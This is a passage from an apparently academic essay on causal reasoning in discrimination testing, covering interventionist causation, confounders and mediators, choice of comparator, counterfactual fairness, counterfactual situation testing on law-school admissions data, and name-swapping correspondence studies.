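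The interventionist definition also allows an omission to be a cause. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, his failure caused its death, since the plant would have lived if he had watered it. On a rival view, a cause must pass something like energy to its effect, so the gardener did not cause the death. Much discrimination consists of failures to act, such as not opening an application or not returning a call, so the interventionist definition suits the subject better.

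### Two meanings of "robust"

The second of the five steps goes from a sufficiently robust pattern to a cause. "Robust" may mean that the pattern keeps recurring, or that it is *invariant*, which in Woodward's sense means that it would continue to hold if someone intervened on the supposed cause. Woodward (2006) warns in *Some varieties of robustness* that people who confuse different notions of robustness end up using the arguments for one to support another. This is a real risk, because Woodward himself, in the blog post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, has used the word to mean invariance.

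In one of his examples, all the coins in his pocket are dimes. This stays true when the weather changes and could stay true for years, but it would be invariant only if putting a penny into the pocket turned the penny into a dime. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, makes the same point about two effects of one cause. Their correlation survives changes in the common cause and in the price of tea in China, but breaks when someone intervenes on either effect.

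If "robust" means invariant, step 2 is true by definition, but seeing a pattern recur isn't enough to show that it is robust. If "robust" means persistent, observation can show that a pattern is robust, but step 2 can fail, as two models of one firm show.

Suppose that for twenty years the firm has hired 20 percent of applicants from a religious minority and 50 percent of all others. Half of the applicants grew up in the north of the country and half in the south. Children usually adopt the most common religion where they grow up, so 80 percent of the northerners belong to the minority, compared with 20 percent of the southerners. Nobody has recorded where the applicants grew up.

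- In model 1, the manager cares about religion. He hires members of the minority with a probability of 0.2 and others with a probability of 0.5.
- In model 2, the manager never learns anyone's religion. He likes southern accents, and hires northerners with a probability of 0.1 and southerners with a probability of 0.6.

Under model 2, the minority's hiring rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, and everyone else's is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. Model 1 gives the same rates. But if an intervention set each applicant's religion without changing their upbringing, model 2 would give everyone the same chance of being hired, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

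| | Minority, as observed | Others, as observed | Religion set to minority | Religion set to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 50% | 35% | 35% |

Another twenty years of hiring records would fit both models equally well, even though an applicant loses 30 points because of religion under model 1 and none under model 2.

Recording where people grew up would separate these two, because the gap would remain among northerners under model 1 and vanish under model 2. More data does not always help, however. Woodward's encyclopedia article contains two systems of equations that imply the same correlations among all the recorded variables. In hiring terms, let R be the region, A the religion (or how strictly someone keeps it) and S the score that an interviewer gives. U and V stand for all the unrecorded influences on A and on S:

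A = aR + U

S = bR + cA + V

Putting the first equation into the second gives

S = (b + ac)R + (cU + V)

The third equation follows by algebra, so it fits the data equally well, but as a causal claim it leaves religion out. An analyst who accepts the first two equations believes that raising A by one unit would change the score by c. Another analyst, who keeps the first equation but replaces the second with the third, believes that raising A would not change the score, and that some unrecorded influence on religion also affects the score by a path that does not go through religion. Preferring the first analyst's view requires assuming that the unrecorded causes of religion are unrelated to those of the score, which cannot be established from the correlations.

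Sometimes the open question is how an attribute affects a decision. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, imagine a university based on Berkeley where men's admission rate is 14 percentage points higher than women's. In one model, the staff ignore sex, but 70 percent of men apply to science departments, compared with 50 percent of women, and science admits 80 percent of its applicants while the arts admit 10 percent. In the other, the staff ignore the department and add 14 points to every man's chances. Changing an applicant's sex would change the chance of admission by 14 points in either model. Changing it while holding the department fixed would have no effect in the first model and would still change the chance by 14 points in the second. An investigator could tell the two models apart from each department's admission rates, but not from the overall gap, however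 many years it lasted.

### Causes that need a background

For Woodward, a relation can be invariant within one range of conditions and break down outside it. Water and fertiliser, for example, make plants grow taller, but not if someone heats the plant to 1000 degrees. Álvarez and Ruggieri's phrase "invariant force" suggests a relation that holds everywhere, which is much more than Woodward requires.

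In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, the philosopher Josh Knobe applies this to racism. Samantha has genes that give her dark skin, and she lives in a society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, so she never learns to read. Knobe puts the probability that she can read at 0.9 − 0.85RG, where R is 1 if the society is racist and G is 1 if she has the genes. The genes lower this probability from 0.9 to 0.05 in the racist society, but have no effect in a society without racism.

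In his reply to Knobe, Woodward accepts that Samantha's genes meet the minimal condition for a cause of her illiteracy, since in her society an intervention on them would change whether she can read. He also thinks most people will be reluctant to call the genes a cause, and with reason, because doing so leaves out that the relation depends on a background that could be different. The sociologist Christopher Jencks made a similar point about a society prejudiced against redheads, where standard measures would rate illiteracy as highly heritable. Woodward adds that people's values influence which changes in the background they think of, but not whether the relation would survive a given change.

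For a discrimination claim, the minimal condition is enough. A black applicant who says that a firm rejected him because of his race is claiming that race makes a difference under the managers the firm has now. The firm can't defend itself by showing that race would make no difference under other managers. But the dependence on background limits what we can conclude from a single test. An effect measured at one firm in one decade may be smaller, larger or absent at another firm or in another decade.

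Therefore, neither persistence nor invariance guarantees the other. Low barometer readings have accompanied storms for as long as barometers have existed, but they don't cause storms. Samantha's skin colour affects whether she can read, but a change in the law on schools could end that relation.

### What could confound sex or race

Region was a confounder in the model with the northern and southern applicants. According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), the spurious path that a confounder creates in a diagram begins with an arrow pointing into the attribute.

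Very little affects a person's sex. Which sperm reaches the egg is close to random and hardly depends on the parents' income, education or address. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) call sex "randomized at conception" and conclude that confounding is not a concern. Conception comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions for an intervention without any experimenter. If women born in a given year earn less at forty than men born in the same year, the gap is close to a total effect of sex, as long as parents have not been choosing the sex of their children.

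That holds for a whole population, and employers rarely see one. If a firm has a bad reputation among women and only outstanding women apply, male and female applicants differ in ability before the firm makes any decision, and equal hiring rates may hide discrimination. The police records had the same problem. A total effect also includes everything that follows from being born a girl, such as how parents and teachers treated her, so it doesn't show how much any one employer contributed.

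Race is not assigned at random. Children inherit it from their parents, usually along with their parents' wealth and neighbourhood. Suppose that 60 percent of white families and 20 percent of black families in a city are well off. Employers ignore race and hire 50 percent of applicants from well-off families and 25 percent of the rest. They will then hire 40 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of black applicants. If a black applicant had been born white into a family with the same wealth, his chances would have been the same, so his own race has no effect on them. The 10-point gap comes from the difference in family wealth.

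Fewer black families are well off, and if banks and employers turned away this applicant's grandparents because they were black, then race caused that gap, but through the grandparents' race rather than the applicant's. Whether family wealth is a confounder or a mediator therefore depends on whose race the analyst changes in the model, and when. Adjusting for wealth may remove a distortion from an estimate about one applicant but also remove the effect of earlier discrimination from an estimate about the group.

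Age is a clearer case. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict who would commit another crime within two years. The share of people it classed as high-risk was 9 percentage points higher among non-white people than among white people. They count age as a confounder, because race does not determine anyone's age, but racial groups may differ in average age and young people may reoffend more. They count earlier offences as mediators, since race may affect who gets a criminal record. Their general template, the *standard fairness model*, sorts every variable other than the attribute and the outcome into one of these two kinds. *PopResume* uses it to study hiring software. Plečko and Bareinboim also list zip code as an example of a confounder, which is harder to accept because an adult's address can easily depend on race, as it did in the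 valley where landlords in the hills refused to rent to one group.

Once an analyst knows the confounders and has measured them all, a standard formula removes the distortion. If C stands for the confounders,

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(Y | a, c) × P(c)

This is the weighting that Freedman and colleagues applied to Berkeley's departments, with C in place of the department. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate it with criminal convictions, which some US states protect as an attribute. Their imaginary firm hires 6 percent of men with a conviction and 20 percent of men without one, compared with 1 percent and 5 percent of women. Half of the applicants are men, and 99 percent of the men but 1 percent of the women have a conviction. Overall, the firm hires 5.95 percent of people with a conviction and 5.15 percent of people without one, so a conviction looks harmless or even slightly helpful. The formula gives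 3.5 percent for people with a conviction and 12.5 percent for people without one. The firm strongly prefers people without convictions, but its preference for men hides this because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man.

At Berkeley, sex probably affected the choice of department, so the weighting removed part of the effect of sex. Here sex comes before conviction, and the weighting removes only the distortion. The formula is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know which one applies.

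### The two frameworks and their history

Álvarez and Ruggieri write that interventionism is "the basis" of both structural causal models and potential outcomes. The hiring models above are small structural causal models. To represent do(A = majority), one replaces the equation that determines religion with "A = majority" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving the changed equations for one applicant, with her unrecorded factors held fixed, gives the outcome she would have had, which is a potential outcome. For a person whose actual outcome is already known, one must first infer her unrecorded factors.

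The potential outcomes framework starts from the outcome a person would have if the attribute took the value a, written Y(a), and needs no equations. The average effect is the difference between the averages of Y(a) and Y(a′). Learning about these from data requires further assumptions. One is *consistency*, which says that if a person actually has the value a, the outcome we observe is Y(a), however she came to have it. Another is ignorability, discussed earlier in connection with the police records, which says that among people with the same confounders, who has which value is unrelated to the potential outcomes.

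Interventionism came after the causal methods it is sometimes said to underlie. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to studies without randomisation in 1974. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo asked which equations would still hold after a change in the system they describe. Pearl published his paper on causal diagrams in 1995. Woodward set out his interventionist account in a 1997 paper, which credited Haavelmo's idea and cited Pearl's similar definition of an intervention, and then in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*.

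For Rubin, Pearl and Woodward, a causal claim concerns what would happen if something set the cause to another value. Woodward remarks that his definition of an effect, as a difference between two interventions, is in substance the one Rubin used. The three approaches differ over what "set" requires. Pearl can replace an equation without asking whether any process could bring about the change. Woodward's conditions describe an actual or possible event with causes of its own. Race is the hard case because several statisticians doubt that anyone can say what changing it would involve.

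Papineau uses the equations but rejects Woodward's account of what causation is. He argues that causation consists in systems of structural equations whose unrecorded terms are independent of one another, and that talk of interventions is a technical way of saying how a cause and an outcome would be related if nothing else that affects the outcome varied with the cause. He finds the interventionist formula "accurate enough, if not necessarily particularly illuminating". A tester who shares his view can still do all the calculations above, so the five-step argument does not depend on Woodward's account.

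### Is the definition circular?

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Each of his four conditions for an intervention contains a causal notion, and he concedes that the circle is larger than critics realised. His theory therefore can't explain causation to someone who doesn't already have the concept. Other theories have similar problems. *Metaphysics of Causation*, an introduction to the field, examines six families of accounts, including those based on laws of nature, probabilities and counterfactuals, and finds that none fully reduces causation to non-causal terms.

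The definition would be useless to a tester if it were circular in a narrower sense, requiring her to know whether X causes Y before she could find out. Woodward argues that his conditions avoid this. The researcher with the application forms must know that her coin toss has no connection with the applicants' experience and that the employer can't recognise the altered forms, but she doesn't need to know whether an applicant's sex matters to him. On this point Woodward prefers his own conditions to Pearl's definition, which requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact. Those mechanisms seem to include any by which X affects Y, and whether there is one is what the tester wants to find out.

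A causal conclusion requires some prior causal knowledge or, as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright puts it, "no causes in, no causes out". When a researcher assigns the attribute by coin flip, she needs only a few modest assumptions, most of which she can check. She needs far more when she works from a firm's hiring records. She must assume that she has listed every confounder, that nothing on the list is a mediator, and that the unrecorded causes of the attribute and of the outcome are unrelated. In the example of the bank and the valley, she could not treat residence as a confounder without knowing how the group had come to live there.

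## Choosing the comparator

Testing Clara's claim also requires causal knowledge, because choosing between Mike and Vincent means deciding how many papers she would have published as a man.

### Two ways to measure similarity

Álvarez and Ruggieri define both comparators with a distance function d, which measures how far apart two people are in their other traits. As before, the complainant has traits x and attribute a, and the comparator has x′ and a′. A ceteris paribus comparator meets two conditions:

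d(x, x′) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′

Here ε is the largest distance the tester will accept. If ε is 0, the comparator must match the complainant in everything except the protected attribute. Mike has as many papers as Clara, so the distance between them is 0.

For a mutatis mutandis comparator, the distance function also takes account of the protected attribute:

d̃((x, a), (x′, a′)) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′

This lets the tester count 12 papers by a mother and 18 papers by a man as the same achievement. Álvarez and Ruggieri prefer to get there in two stages. A model g converts the complainant's traits into those she would have had in the other group, and the tester then looks for someone close to the converted traits by the ordinary distance:

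d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε

If g converts Clara's 12 papers into 18, she is at distance 0 from Vincent and 6 from Mike.

If the attribute does not affect the other traits, g leaves them unchanged and both definitions pick out the same people. If it does, the choice of comparator depends on g. Without a model that yields the figure of 18, Clara's lawyer could just as well choose a man with 25 papers.

### Direct and total effects

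Comparing Clara with Mike changes her sex but keeps her number of papers at 12, so it measures the direct effect of sex on the decision. Comparing her with Vincent lets the number of papers change along with her sex, so it measures the total effect. Suppose the university grants tenure to anyone with at least 15 papers. It refuses both Clara and Mike, so the direct effect is zero, but it grants tenure to Vincent, so there is a total effect.

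Now suppose that the committee secretly adds 4 papers to every man's count. Mike gets tenure with a count of 16. Comparing Clara with Mike reveals the bonus, but comparing her with Vincent does not, because he would get tenure even without it. Measured in papers, the direct effect of sex is now 4, the effect through publications is 6 and the total effect is 10.

Álvarez and Ruggieri think the ceteris paribus comparator is useful for uncovering direct discrimination, where the question is how the committee treated sex itself. The mutatis mutandis comparator suits a complaint that a neutral rule passes on a disadvantage that arose elsewhere.

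A tester can also adjust some traits and hold others fixed. Suppose 4 of Clara's 6 missing papers are due to childcare at home and 2 are due to extra teaching the university gives women. Someone who thinks the university should be held responsible only for the teaching would compare her with a man who has 14 papers, whom the university would also refuse. Someone who thinks it should be held responsible for both would compare her with Vincent. Which man to choose is a legal and moral question about which causal routes count, as is whether to hold department fixed in the Berkeley case.

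### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for computing what would have happened to one person has three steps. Take a model in which a mother publishes 6 papers fewer than the same person would have published as a father:

papers = U − 6 × (1 for a mother, 0 for a father)

U stands for everything else that affects how much someone publishes, such as ability, field and luck.

1. *Abduction* infers the unrecorded factors from what is known about the person. Clara is a mother with 12 papers, so her U is 18.
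2. *Action* replaces the value of the attribute and leaves the other equations alone. Clara becomes a father.
3. *Prediction* solves the equations again with the inferred U. Clara would have published 18 − 0 = 18 papers.

The abduction step makes the answer specific to Clara rather than to the average woman. If she had published 20 papers, her counterpart would have 26.

The procedure also works in the other direction. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority's software uses people's incomes to estimate how likely they are to commit fraud. On a scale from 0 to 1, income is 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob, a local, has an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2. With the same U, he would have had an income of 0.7 as an immigrant.

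In these examples, the recorded traits determine U exactly. Often they only make some values of U more probable than others, and the three steps then give a range of possible counterparts, each with a probability.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this calculation into a standard for software that makes predictions about people. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with traits x and attribute a, and for every possible prediction y and alternative attribute a′,

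P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript is the value to which an intervention sets the attribute. The part after the bar is the same on both sides, so the two probabilities concern the same person. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) say informally that the prediction, given what is known about a person, would have been the same if that person's protected attribute had been different. The tax authority's software meets the standard for Bob if it gives the same probability of fraud for an income of 0.7 as for 0.9.

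Leaving the attribute out of the data is not enough to meet this standard. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers cause more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so charging more for red cars overcharges them. If the relations are linear, the insurer can solve the problem by including race in the calculation, which separates the effect of race on car colour from the effect of aggression. More generally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that the protected attribute does not affect. In Clara's case, that means using her U of 18 rather than her 12 papers.

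If the tenure committee takes this advice and grants tenure to anyone whose U is at least 15, Clara gets tenure and Mike, whose U is 12, does not. The committee is counterfactually fair, but Mike can point to a woman with the same number of papers who got tenure when he didn't, and on a ceteris paribus comparison he has a claim of direct discrimination. The old rule, which counted only papers, passes the test with Mike as comparator and fails it with Vincent. As long as sex affects how much people publish, a committee that rewards publishing can't pass the test with both comparators. Kusner and colleagues note in their supplement that two people from different groups who share the same recorded traits usually differ in their unrecorded factors, so a counterfactually fair predictor will often treat them differently.

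Some researchers doubt that counterfactual fairness adds much to a simple comparison of groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it amounts to *demographic parity*, giving favourable decisions to each group at the same rate. One half of the argument, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, holds whenever nothing confounds the attribute. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for the Berkeley example, where counterfactual fairness would require equal overall admission rates. The university could therefore fail the test even if every department treated men and women alike.

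But equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness, as Silva (2024) replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Suppose half of a firm's male applicants and half of its female applicants pass a test, and the firm hires everyone who passes. In one possible world, sex has no effect on anyone's result. In another, everyone who passed would have failed as a member of the other sex, and everyone who failed would have passed. The firm's records are the same in both worlds, but the firm is counterfactually fair to all its applicants in the first and to none in the second. Silva argues that for any predictor with equal rates, someone can find a world of the second kind that fits the data.

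Even an experiment that assigned sex at random would not distinguish the two worlds, because half of each sex would pass in both. This is why Kusner and colleagues call the equations behind counterfactuals "in general unfalsifiable". People reject the second world because of what they know about tests and sex, not because of anything in the firm's records.

### One law-school applicant

Kusner and colleagues tried their standard on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year grades from undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. A predictor that also used race and sex had a typical error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894, but both predictors would still have given different predictions if the student's race had been different. Two counterfactually fair predictors were less accurate, with errors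 of 0.918 and 0.929.

Álvarez and Ruggieri use the same data for a different purpose. They treat the students as applicants to a top law school and invent an admission rule based on the median scores for Yale:

0.6 × grades + 0.4 × test ≥ 20.8

Grades go up to 4.00 and the test score up to 48, so the test decides nearly everything. A whole extra point in grades adds 0.6 to the total, while ten extra points on the test add 4. With R = 1 for a non-white applicant and G = 1 for a woman, their causal model, which they estimated by linear regression, is

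grades = 3.21 − 0.22R + 0.13G + U₁

test = 37.8 − 4.64R − 0.61G + U₂

Take a non-white man with grades of 3.5 and a test score of 43. His total is 2.1 + 17.2 = 19.3, so the school rejects him. The three steps give his white counterpart:

- Abduction: U₁ = 3.5 − 3.21 + 0.22 = 0.51, and U₂ = 43 − 37.8 + 4.64 = 9.84.
- Action: R = 0.
- Prediction: grades = 3.21 + 0.51 = 3.72, and test = 37.8 + 9.84 = 47.64.

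The counterpart's total is 0.6 × 3.72 + 0.4 × 47.64 ≈ 21.3, and the school admits him.

In this model, being white would raise every non-white applicant's total by the same amount, 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64 ≈ 1.99. The decision therefore changes only for those whose totals lie between about 18.8 and 20.8. Being male would raise a woman's total by only 0.4 × 0.61 − 0.6 × 0.13 ≈ 0.17, because women's slightly better grades partly offset their slightly lower test scores.

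### Situation testing on 21,790 records

A single comparison may rest on a borderline case, so Álvarez and Ruggieri compare groups of similar people. They start from *situation testing*, a legal method that sends matched people to the same decision-maker. In 2011 Ruggieri and two colleagues adapted it to records of past decisions. For each non-white applicant, the tester finds the 50 non-white and 50 white applicants whose grades and test scores are closest to that applicant's. If the school rejected a larger share of the non-white group than of the white group, the tester counts a possible case of discrimination.

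In *counterfactual situation testing*, the tester centres the white group on the applicant's counterfactual instead. For the man in the example, the tester looks for white applicants with grades near 3.72 and a test score near 47.64, rather than near his actual 3.5 and 43. The non-white group stays the same. The two methods therefore correspond to the ceteris paribus and mutatis mutandis comparators, respectively.

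The table gives the number of possible cases. It also includes a result from Alvarez and Ruggieri's earlier paper, which comes from checking only whether the decision on each applicant would change.

| Method | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Situation testing, 25 neighbours | 40 | 117 |
| Situation testing, 50 neighbours | 61 | 229 |
| Situation testing, 500 neighbours | 108 | 492 |
| Counterfactual version, 25 neighbours | 296 | 106 |
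| Counterfactual version, 50 neighbours | 337 | 253 |
| Counterfactual version, 500 neighbours | 605 | 605 |
| Applicant's own counterfactual only | 231 | 56 |

With 50 neighbours, the counterfactual version finds about five and a half times as many race cases, but only a tenth more gender cases. Álvarez and Ruggieri attribute the difference to the larger effect of race on grades and test scores. They treat all the figures as evidence of potential discrimination.

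However, the rule doesn't use race or gender. Any two applicants with the same grades and test score get the same decision, so there is no direct discrimination in these data. If every neighbour had matched the applicant exactly, ordinary situation testing would have found no cases. The 61 and the 229 must come from neighbours whose grades or test scores differ slightly from the applicant's.

The admission figures show how this happens. The school admits 0.94 percent of non-white applicants, or about 33 people, and 2.58 percent of white applicants, or about 470. Because so few non-white applicants are admitted, at least 17 of a non-white applicant's 50 non-white neighbours were rejected, however strong she is, while all 50 of her white neighbours could have been admitted. The number of cases also rises with the number of neighbours, as expected when larger groups include worse matches. A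 single extra rejection out of 50 is enough to count as a case. Álvarez and Ruggieri's method can attach a confidence interval to each case and discard those that may be due to chance, but they did not do this for these counts.

The same problem affects the counterfactual version, so it is easier to start from the last row of the table. According to the model, 231 non-white applicants would have got in if they had been white. That is a total effect of race, and all of it reached the school through grades and test scores. Using 50 neighbours adds about a hundred cases. Some are applicants whose white counterparts narrowly miss the cutoff but have neighbours who pass it. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider finding these borderline cases an advantage of their method, but other cases probably result from imperfect matching. Only 56 women would have got in as men, so most of the 253 gender cases probably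 reflect the neighbours rather than the effect of being a woman.

If the model is right, the 231 applicants lost a place because of disadvantages that arose before they applied. They could use this to support a claim of indirect discrimination, but not a claim that the school treated anyone worse on the ground of race. The school could try to answer the indirect discrimination claim by showing that it needs the test.

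### Similarity as a value judgement

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that treating like people alike is a circular principle, because one must first decide what makes people alike. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept this and conclude that nobody can sell any of these tools as unbiased. In the law-school example, a score of 43 counts the same whoever earned it under the ceteris paribus comparator, while under the mutatis mutandis comparator a non-white applicant's 43 is equal to a white applicant's 47.64.

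Even the ordinary distance function involves such a judgement. Álvarez and Ruggieri's function divides each difference by the trait's range and averages the results. If both scales run from zero, a gap of 0.4 in grades counts as much as a gap of 4.8 on the test, but the test gap matters eight times as much under the admission rule. A tester who weighted the traits as the school does would find different neighbours.

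Álvarez and Ruggieri offer two replies. The first is that someone who has to find comparators for thousands of complainants needs a formula, because arguing over each pair would take too long. The second is that a causal model turns part of the dispute into a question about what would have happened. Two people who disagree about whether 43 equals 47.64 can at least investigate how many points an applicant loses by being non-white.

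The second reply is only partly successful. People who agreed on the figure of 4.64 could still disagree about whether a law school should admit applicants on the scores they have or on those they would have had. The law settles some of these questions, for example by letting an employer insist on qualifications that the job needs. Where it does, the tester applies the law's standard of similarity, and the charge of circularity is much weaker. The charge remains serious where the standard is in dispute, as it is over Clara's papers.

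### Disputes about the causal model

People may also disagree about the causal model. In the 2025 version of their paper, Alvarez and Ruggieri write that a causal model of the data has no ground truth and describes "an agreed view on the discrimination problem", which need not be the correct one. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, that there are no feedback loops, and that the effects of unrecorded factors add to those of the recorded ones. They call the first assumption "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test. They defend the model on the grounds that it makes these assumptions explicit, so the parties to a dispute can argue about them.

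Researchers have modelled the law-school data in different ways. In one of Kusner and colleagues' models, an unrecorded quantity called knowledge affects grades, test scores and first-year results, whereas Álvarez and Ruggieri's model treats the unrecorded influences on grades and on the test as separate. *FairPFN* (2025) uses a third model for the same survey. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies another kind of counterfactual to the data and finds that the choice of counterfactual can affect which predictor to use.

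The survey also covers only people who reached law school, so it has the same kind of gap as the police records. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) uses the law-school example to show that a model fitted to such a group can give the wrong counterfactuals, even counterfactuals about sex. Many people never finish college, so they have no grades to record. If obstacles keep all but the most determined members of a disadvantaged group from applying, those who apply will rank unusually high on unrecorded factors, and the regression will understate the harm the obstacles do to the group.

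The model's results can be checked against its assumptions that race has no causes and is unrelated to the unrecorded factors. If that is right, non-white applicants would have had the same spread of scores as white applicants had they been white, and the school would have admitted about 2.6 percent of them. But adding the 231 applicants to the 33 whom the school admitted gives 264 out of about 3,500, or 7.5 percent. The model makes the average non-white applicant's counterpart resemble the average white applicant, but it produces far too many counterparts with top scores.

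One probable reason is that "non-white" combines groups with different average scores, so the model adds 4.64 points even for applicants whose own group never lost that many. Another is that real scores stop at 48, but the model can produce higher ones. Many of the 231 may therefore be artifacts of the model. An alternative is to match people by rank within their group, so that a woman who did better than 90 percent of women corresponds to a man who did better than 90 percent of men. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention a method of this general kind, based on quantile regression. It avoids scores above 48, but it assumes that people would keep their rank if they changed groups.

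Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested their method on 5,000 invented loan applications. They had written the bias into the data, so they knew the correct model. The bank's rule rejected 60.9 percent of the women. It would have rejected 38.7 percent of the same women if they had been men, almost the same as the 39.2 percent of actual men it rejected. The three steps therefore work when the equations are correct, but the law-school equations probably are not.

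Valério and colleagues try to measure how much the choice of causal model matters. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ ways to draw causal arrows among ten variables without creating loops, too many to examine by hand. So they resample the data many times and run a *causal discovery* algorithm on each sample to find diagrams that fit the correlations, and an expert can rule out some arrows in advance. Valério and colleagues then compute everyone's counterfactual under each resulting diagram and count how often a classifier's decision changes.

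In a trial on invented data with one protected attribute and two other traits, the algorithm started with no expert knowledge. One classifier would have accepted an average of 21 percent of the people it rejected in one group had they belonged to the other group, but this share ranged from 0 to 68 percent depending on the causal diagram. Ruling out arrows from the traits to the attribute raised the average to 60 percent and narrowed the range to between 50 and 71 percent. Forbidding any effect of the attribute on the first trait instead lowered the share to 0.3 percent, again with a narrow range. An expert who wrongly imposed that last restriction would have been confident that the classifier was fair.

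The researchers also trained three classifiers on records of 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, without giving them race as an input. Assuming that nothing in the diagrams caused race, age or sex, they found that 27 to 42 percent of the white defendants a classifier predicted would not reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been black. For each classifier, the figure varied by less than five percentage points across the diagrams.

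The narrow range is strong evidence that the choice among those diagrams does not matter much here. But all of the diagrams assume that there are no hidden common causes and that effects are linear. They also rule out the possibility that a family's history affects both a child's race and the child's later record, as wealth did in the example of the black and white job applicants. The range does not account for errors in any of these assumptions.

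### People who hardly exist

The simplest way to build a comparator is to change only the protected attribute in a record, but the result can describe a person who is unlikely to exist. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) tests neural networks this way and needs a rule of thumb to stop a record changed from male to female from keeping the family role of husband. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, describe a less obvious case in lending. Because American cities are segregated, changing an applicant's race but not the zip code may produce a combination that rarely or never occurs. How the lender's software treats such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

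Popoola and Sheppard use a real person as the comparator instead. They list the financial features that a lender may legitimately consider, such as income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and leave out zip code because it can stand in for race. For each applicant, they find the member of the other group with the closest financial features and the same repayment outcome. They don't adjust the match's zip code or other characteristics. If nobody is close enough, the applicant stays unmatched.

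Popoola and Sheppard then ask whether the software gives each feature the same weight for both people, even if it approves both. They do not claim causal validity for these matches. Their method combines the two kinds of comparator by holding the financial features fixed and letting the rest vary as they do between real people. That suits cases where a lender is accused of treating applicants with similar finances differently. But income may depend on race or sex as much as zip code does, and treating it as a legitimate feature means deciding that the lender need not justify that dependence. The matching also relies on repayment records, which exist only for people who received a loan.

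Adjusting the other traits does not always produce a believable person either. In the law-school model, any non-white applicant who scored above 43.36 on the test has a white counterpart with a score above 48, the highest possible. The counterpart of the man in the worked example scored 47.64, just below that limit.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) avoids both the distance function and the causal model by testing only whether a particular decision changes. Its method neutralises the inputs that stand in for a protected attribute and runs the hiring software again. An auditor needs only to be able to query the software, so the method is practical for systems already in use. She still has to decide which inputs stand in for the attribute. For the law-school rule, she would have to say whether a test on which non-white students score 4.64 points lower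 is a proxy for race. If she decides it isn't, the audit would find no discrimination in the 231 decisions. If she decides it is, she would have to neutralise the main basis for the school's choice.

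## Experiments that change a name

The comparators in the law-school and loan examples came from past records or a causal model, and both can be disputed. Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by inventing the applicants.

In an *audit study*, researchers send decision-makers matched applicants who differ in a sign of the protected attribute, and count how often each group succeeds. Some audit studies send actors to interviews. Others, called *correspondence studies*, send only written applications and change the name at the top.

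A correspondence study works like the earlier experiment with coin flips and application forms, but it randomizes a name such as Emily or Lakisha instead of the entry for sex. Over enough applications, the two groups will be alike on average in everything but the name, including features the researcher never thought of measuring. She therefore doesn't have to list or adjust for confounders, and the difference between the two callback rates is the effect of the name.

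The experiment therefore seems to carry out the fourth and fifth steps of the argument directly. Álvarez and Ruggieri count correspondence studies among the traditional tools that compare a complainant with a comparator. Because the credentials on the page stay the same, the comparator here is of the ceteris paribus kind, and the experiment measures a direct effect. There is a dispute over whether swapping the name changes race itself or only a signal of it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) traces this dispute to the idea that race is socially constructed.

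### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They made realistic but fictitious résumés by taking real ones from job-search websites and swapping schools and employers between the two cities. They sorted these into better and weaker résumés and sent most advertisers four, two of each quality. In each pair, they gave one résumé, chosen at random, a black-sounding name.

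They chose names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979 that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect someone with each name to be. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively black in the birth records but which many people did not perceive as black.

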